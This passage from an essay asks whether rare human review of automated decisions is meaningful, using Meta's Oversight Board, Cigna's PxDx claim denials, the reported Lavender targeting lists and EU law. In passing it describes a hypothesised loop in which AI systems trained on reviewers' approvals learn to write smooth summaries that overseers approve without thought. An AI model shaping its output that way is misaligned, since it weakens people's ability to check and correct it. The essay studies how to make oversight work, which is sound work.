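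Precedents also cannot settle questions that never reach the body that sets them. Until 2026, users could appeal to the Board about particular posts but not about penalties on their accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025). The Board first ruled on an account ban in June 2026, in a case Meta had referred to it. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* reports that Meta had banned an Instagram account with 70,000 followers for threatening a journalist, and that the Board agreed with the ban. The case drew more than 750 public comments, many from people who complained instead that Meta had disabled their accounts automatically, with no explanation and no way to appeal.

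A ruling on a man who threatened a journalist gives little help to people whose cases are almost nothing like his. The Oversight Board tried to help them through recommendations instead, asking Meta to let users explain themselves in writing when they appeal and to tell them when AI has played a part in a penalty.

The Board's September 2026 decisions on AI-generated videos took the same approach. One concerned the activist, and the other a fake video in which a Scottish politician appeared to make a remark about refugees. Meta had left the second video up, arguing in part that none of its trusted partners, the outside organisations whose reports get special attention, had flagged it. The rulings removed two videos, but the Board also recommended that Meta use signs of AI manipulation when deciding which reports to review first. That could lead to human review of thousands of fake videos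 that no one appeals.

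## Whether rare escalation is only symbolic

The Oversight Board decides about one appeal in 8,600, and the bank sends one payment in a hundred to a reviewer. Critics say that an organisation can point to these few cases as proof that people are in control while its software settles nearly everything. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The volume of decisions grows and human attention does not, so the share of decisions that a person examines falls towards zero.
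2. The reviews that remain are too brief, or come too late, to change outcomes.
3. The reviewer's presence still makes the process look controlled, and it shifts blame from the organisation to the reviewer.
4. Escalation therefore legitimises decisions that it does not control.

By the staffing formula, the 139 reviewers who can examine 1% of a million payments a day could examine only 0.001% of a billion a day. In SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026), the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg describes the same trend in companies that run AI agents, where people end up handling occasional exceptions and miss more problems.

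Yet review can be symbolic whatever share of decisions it covers. If a doctor signs all of an insurer's refusals without reading the files, every refusal has been reviewed, but only on paper. The argument that rare escalation is symbolic therefore rests mainly on what reviewers do with the cases they get, and on what their presence allows others to claim.

### What reviewers can catch

Many laws rely on the person who looks at a decision to catch its errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

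Green argues that research supports none of these approaches. Restricting solely automated decisions gives organisations an incentive to add a person who approves everything. Giving people discretion to override the software often fails too. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and US judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Explaining how the software works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to software but does not remove it.

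There are exceptions. Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Much of the evidence also comes from people who get advice from software on every case, such as judges who see a risk score for each defendant. The bank's reviewers get a case because the software has declined to settle it, and they may see no recommendation. The findings apply more directly if the reviewers see a risk score.

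People get worse at handling escalated cases as those cases become rarer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators have when they must step in, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A fraud analyst who sees only the payments the software could not classify gradually loses her sense of what an ordinary payment looks like.

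Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train systems on people's approvals, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system learns to write smooth summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought. This is a hypothesis about how several known effects might combine, and some of the evidence is thin. For example, they cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from deciding whether to stop an action.

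### Control and blame

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In this case, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

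One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators. A misleading reading led the operators to believe there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters and that others had designed the control room.

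The operators' role in the accident was not symbolic, since their decision turned off the pumps. They had the power to intervene but lacked the information to use it well. An organisation that responds to the charge of symbolic review by giving reviewers more power may therefore cause more accidents of this kind.

A later case fits the concept more closely. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber the next year, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a real duty to watch the road and could have braked. But Uber had designed her job, which was dull because the car usually drove without her help.

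Green finds the same pattern in government. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators and the vendors blamed the officers' process. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved criticism, but their superiors decided to give them such an unreliable tool.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

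In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The software compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. Formally, this was an escalation, because the claim went to a person with authority over the outcome.

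Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor described clearing 50 claims in ten seconds. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for those two months.

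Cigna's own figures suggest why it did not hire them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives said that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor reading it, could cost a few hundred dollars. If those figures are right, genuine review would have cost more than the denials saved, so it would have been cheaper to keep paying for the test without review, as Cigna had until then.

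Appeals were unlikely to catch the errors, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to contest a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to check for a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

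Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a public reply, it said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and uses no artificial intelligence. It said its medical directors review the mismatched claims after patients have been treated, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It added that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that Medicare denies mismatched claims in a similar way. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

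No court has decided who is right. Patients sued in 2023. In 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead but dismissed their claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs whose cases, Cigna said, had never gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the parties were still exchanging evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

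Even if parts of Cigna's reply are true, they don't justify the review. If the codes alone settle a claim under a published policy, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could say openly that software decides. A doctor can't exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds on the claims that need it.

### Twenty seconds for a target

The other case comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the excerpt published by Longreads (2024), officers received sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the system's lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source called himself a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each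 target, mainly to make sure it was a man. A second source, quoted by Common Dreams, said the check took "just a few seconds".

Checking a target's sex can reveal that the system has the wrong person, for instance because a woman is using the phone it tracked, but not whether a man is a fighter, which determines whether the army may attack him. +972 also reported that the army widened its use of the lists after a manual check of a sample found the system was right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people the system reportedly marked at its peak would have been wrongly marked. By this account, the army used a sample audit as a reason to stop examining individuals, although such an audit cannot identify which people outside the sample were wrongly marked.

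The Israeli military disputes this. According to The Conversation, it said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the definitions in international law. In a statement published by The Guardian, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree, since in both a machine gathers data and a person acts on it. They differ on what the person does before acting. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. Officers could also have spent only 20 seconds on each target even if a written rule required them to examine it.

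A Patriot crew has a minute to decide because a missile is on its way. People who approve names on a target list usually have no such deadline, so if the sources are right that they spent 20 seconds on each name, that pace came from a choice about how many targets to approve.

### How much a few reviews can change

Defenders of escalation can reply that it should be judged by how many outcomes it changes, not by the share of cases a person sees, because one review can change many outcomes. Suppose the bank's reviewers examine 1,000 payments a day and overturn 200 decisions. If ten of those cases each expose a fault that affected 500 other payments, and engineers trace and correct those too, the bank corrects 5,200 decisions. With ten times the staff but no tracing, it would correct about 2,000. The Oversight Board's ruling on "shaheed" also affected many decisions, since it changed the rule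 for every later post.

Reviewing one escalated case can correct many others only where the errors share a cause and the bank looks for it. Escalation alone doesn't make a bank look. Cigna could have treated van Terheyden's successful appeal as evidence about every patient tested for a first deficiency, or paid his $350 and left its list unchanged. The critics are right that rare escalation is only symbolic in any organisation that does the latter.

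Scale also does not dictate how long a review takes. In the breast-screening trial, software reduced the radiologists' reading and they found more cancers, because the programme used the time saved to examine the images most likely to matter. Holding payments or capping volume can also stop a review from coming too late. According to reports, Cigna's reviews took 1.2 seconds and Lavender's took 20 because managers let the number of cases determine the time for each.

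Mitchell and colleagues list ways to protect reviewers' judgment. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the software's, take enforced breaks, and regularly handle ordinary cases without software. If the bank's analysts spent 5% of their time on unaided cases, the bank would need seven or eight analysts in addition to its 139. Green agrees that having people decide before they see the software's answer can help, but doubts that such measures can fully repair oversight. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which gives his doubt some support, although they had none of these aids.

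The law can leave blame with the organisation that chose the system, the threshold and the staffing. UK rules already do this in part by requiring banks to reimburse most scam victims, whether software or an analyst released the money. Under such a rule, a bank gains no protection by hiring a reviewer who approves everything.

Green also argues that even perfect overseers would lend respectability to systems that should not exist, and he counts police facial recognition among them. Escalation cannot answer this objection, however good the review, because the objection is to the system's purpose. A government that responds to a demand for a ban by citing human review has therefore not addressed it.

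### Whether a person is owed a human judgment

So far the defence has been based on outcomes. But the customer whose £8,000 payment the bank refused may say that a person should consider her reasons, regardless of how that affects the bank's error rate.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined this claim in "A Right to a Human Decision", published in the Virginia Law Review in 2020. He considered whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, a duty to treat them as individuals, or wider social effects could justify such a right, and concluded that none of these justifies a general one. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In Cigna's process, as former employees described it, a person signed every denial but patients got neither accuracy nor a hearing, which shows why a right to a human decision gives people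 little protection on its own.

Others defend human judgment on narrower grounds. Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, argues that when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, treating people justly as individuals requires human judgment. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment in turn, a condition no machine meets.

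The strength of these arguments depends on what is being decided. Whether a payee is a known fraudster is a matter of fact, and a customer gains little from having a person get it wrong instead of a machine. But when a bank is deciding whether to overrule a fully informed adult, she may give a reason that no rule foresaw, and someone has to be able to accept it. The claim to a human judgment is therefore strongest in conflicts between norms, which are the cases designers propose to escalate.

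Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, state a view and contest the decision.

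Green points out that, read literally, Article 22 does not cover a decision with any nominal human involvement. Regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance that a "token gesture" does not count. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to refusal almost every time. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how far the score determines the result, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

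Review capacity can also cover a right to intervention on request, but, as with the platforms' appeals, only while most people do not use it. If the bank's software refuses 5,000 payments a day and a tenth of those customers ask for a person, 15-minute conversations would occupy about 21 reviewers. If all of them asked, the bank would need 208.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

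These duties were due to apply from August 2026. As The National Law Review reported in July, an amending law has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 would not cover a bank's payment filter, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes software that detects financial fraud. The Act also does not apply to military systems.

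### What survives of the three purposes

Escalation can correct errors, let someone with the right to decide choose between values, and make a person answerable for the decision. Scale affects these purposes differently.

Correcting errors survives best. Triage, sampling and precedent all serve it, at the cost of the individual remedy for people whose errors nobody traces.

When escalation is rare, people still keep part of the choice between values. A board can decide how to treat customers who knowingly pay a suspected scammer, and it can review sampled cases to see how its ruling works in practice. But someone still has to speak to each customer to learn whether the ruling applies, and triage may rank a case too low for that to happen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a layered design that fits this need, in which people approve and review the system as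 a whole, watch its operation for exceptions, and decide individual cases that are above a certain value or involve vulnerable groups.

When escalation is rare, a person can answer for most decisions only by answering for the policy that produced them. A director who approves the bank's threshold can accept responsibility for it knowing that it lets through about 1,000 wrong payments a day, although she knows nothing about the individual customers. An analyst who reads one file properly can answer for that payment. Nobody can answer in that way for each of the 990,000 payments that no person saw, and if an organisation claims that someone does, the review it describes is symbolic.

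### Tests of real review

Whether a particular arrangement is symbolic is something an outsider can measure, given access to its records.

The bank can have experienced analysts work through a set of cases without time pressure and compare their time per case with the time reviewers spend in practice. A rough comparison is usually enough. At Cigna, reviews averaged 1.2 seconds, or 1/250 of a five-minute review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time falls while the approval rate stays constant, and whether review time fails to rise as cases become more complex. Cigna already had such data but used it to measure productivity, sending its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many claims each had cleared.

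The authority to refuse a case is not enough for real supervision. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how a computational biology laboratory evaluates AI agents, sets out four conditions for oversight: knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and intervention in time. Without the others, a pause button gives only the appearance of supervision. The bank can check what happened to analysts who stopped payments. If they had to justify each stop to a sales manager and nobody had to justify a release, they have less power than the manual suggests.

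**Verdicts on test cases.** Planted errors show whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but the bank should also count how often they overturn right ones. The useful figure is the difference:

share of wrong recommendations overturned − share of right recommendations overturned

A reviewer who approves everything scores zero, as does one who overturns half of all cases at random. A reviewer who overturns 80% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones scores 75 points. This measure avoids a flaw that Green finds in guidance that treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign of sham review. Such guidance encourages pointless overrides, even though reviewers should rarely need to override accurate software.

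Conflicts between duties have no known right answer, but the bank can still test whether reviewers are using their own judgment or following the software. It can give reviewers the same files from closed cases, but show some a recommendation to release the money and others a recommendation to refuse. If 90% of the first group release it and only 15% of the second do, the recommendation determines most of the decisions.

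**Effect on later decisions.** The bank can count how many overturned decisions led it to change a rule or reopen similar cases. If analysts overturn the same kind of refusal for the same reason every month, they help the customers whose cases they review but don't improve the system. Because of the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, the software should learn only from reviews that do well on the other tests.

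Applied to the two reported cases, the tests give the following picture. Both organisations dispute the accounts on which it rests.

| Test | Cigna's PxDx, according to former employees | Lavender, according to +972's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Time against need | 1.2 seconds on average, file unopened | About 20 seconds, raw intelligence not required |
| Power to stop | Authority to refuse, but no patient file to judge from | Authority to refuse, exercised mainly when the target was a woman |
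| Verdicts on test cases | None reported | None reported |
| Effect on later decisions | None reported | A sample check led to wider use of the lists |

Any of these measures can mislead once reviewers' pay depends on it. For example, an analyst can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers may use for other purposes. Using several tests together makes them harder to game, and someone other than the fraud desk should run them, since the desk's manager has an incentive to find that review is real.

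### When review fails the tests

Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should show with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and then win approval in a public process. Until it does, others should assume that the oversight is ineffective. He thinks people should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. Bloomberg is stricter about companies and would never let AI agents make decisions that directly affect the business.

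Having people decide every payment may be worse than escalating only a few. People deciding alone also make mistakes, and the bank would need nearly 14,000 reviewers to spend five minutes on each of its million payments. Green's position allows for this better than Bloomberg's, because he accepts mostly or wholly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is involved. For a rent payment to a familiar landlord, a failed test is a reason for the bank to stop claiming that people review the decision, say that software makes it, and remain liable for the software's errors.

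If the test fails for decisions that call for judgment or cause harm nobody can undo, the bank could withdraw the software's authority over that class of payments alone, such as refusals to customers who say they understand the risk, and accept a longer queue. Volume is often a weaker excuse than it seems, because the organisation chose it. Cigna could have gone on paying for the nerve test without review, as it had before 2014, and an army that cannot examine every target on its list can attack fewer of them.
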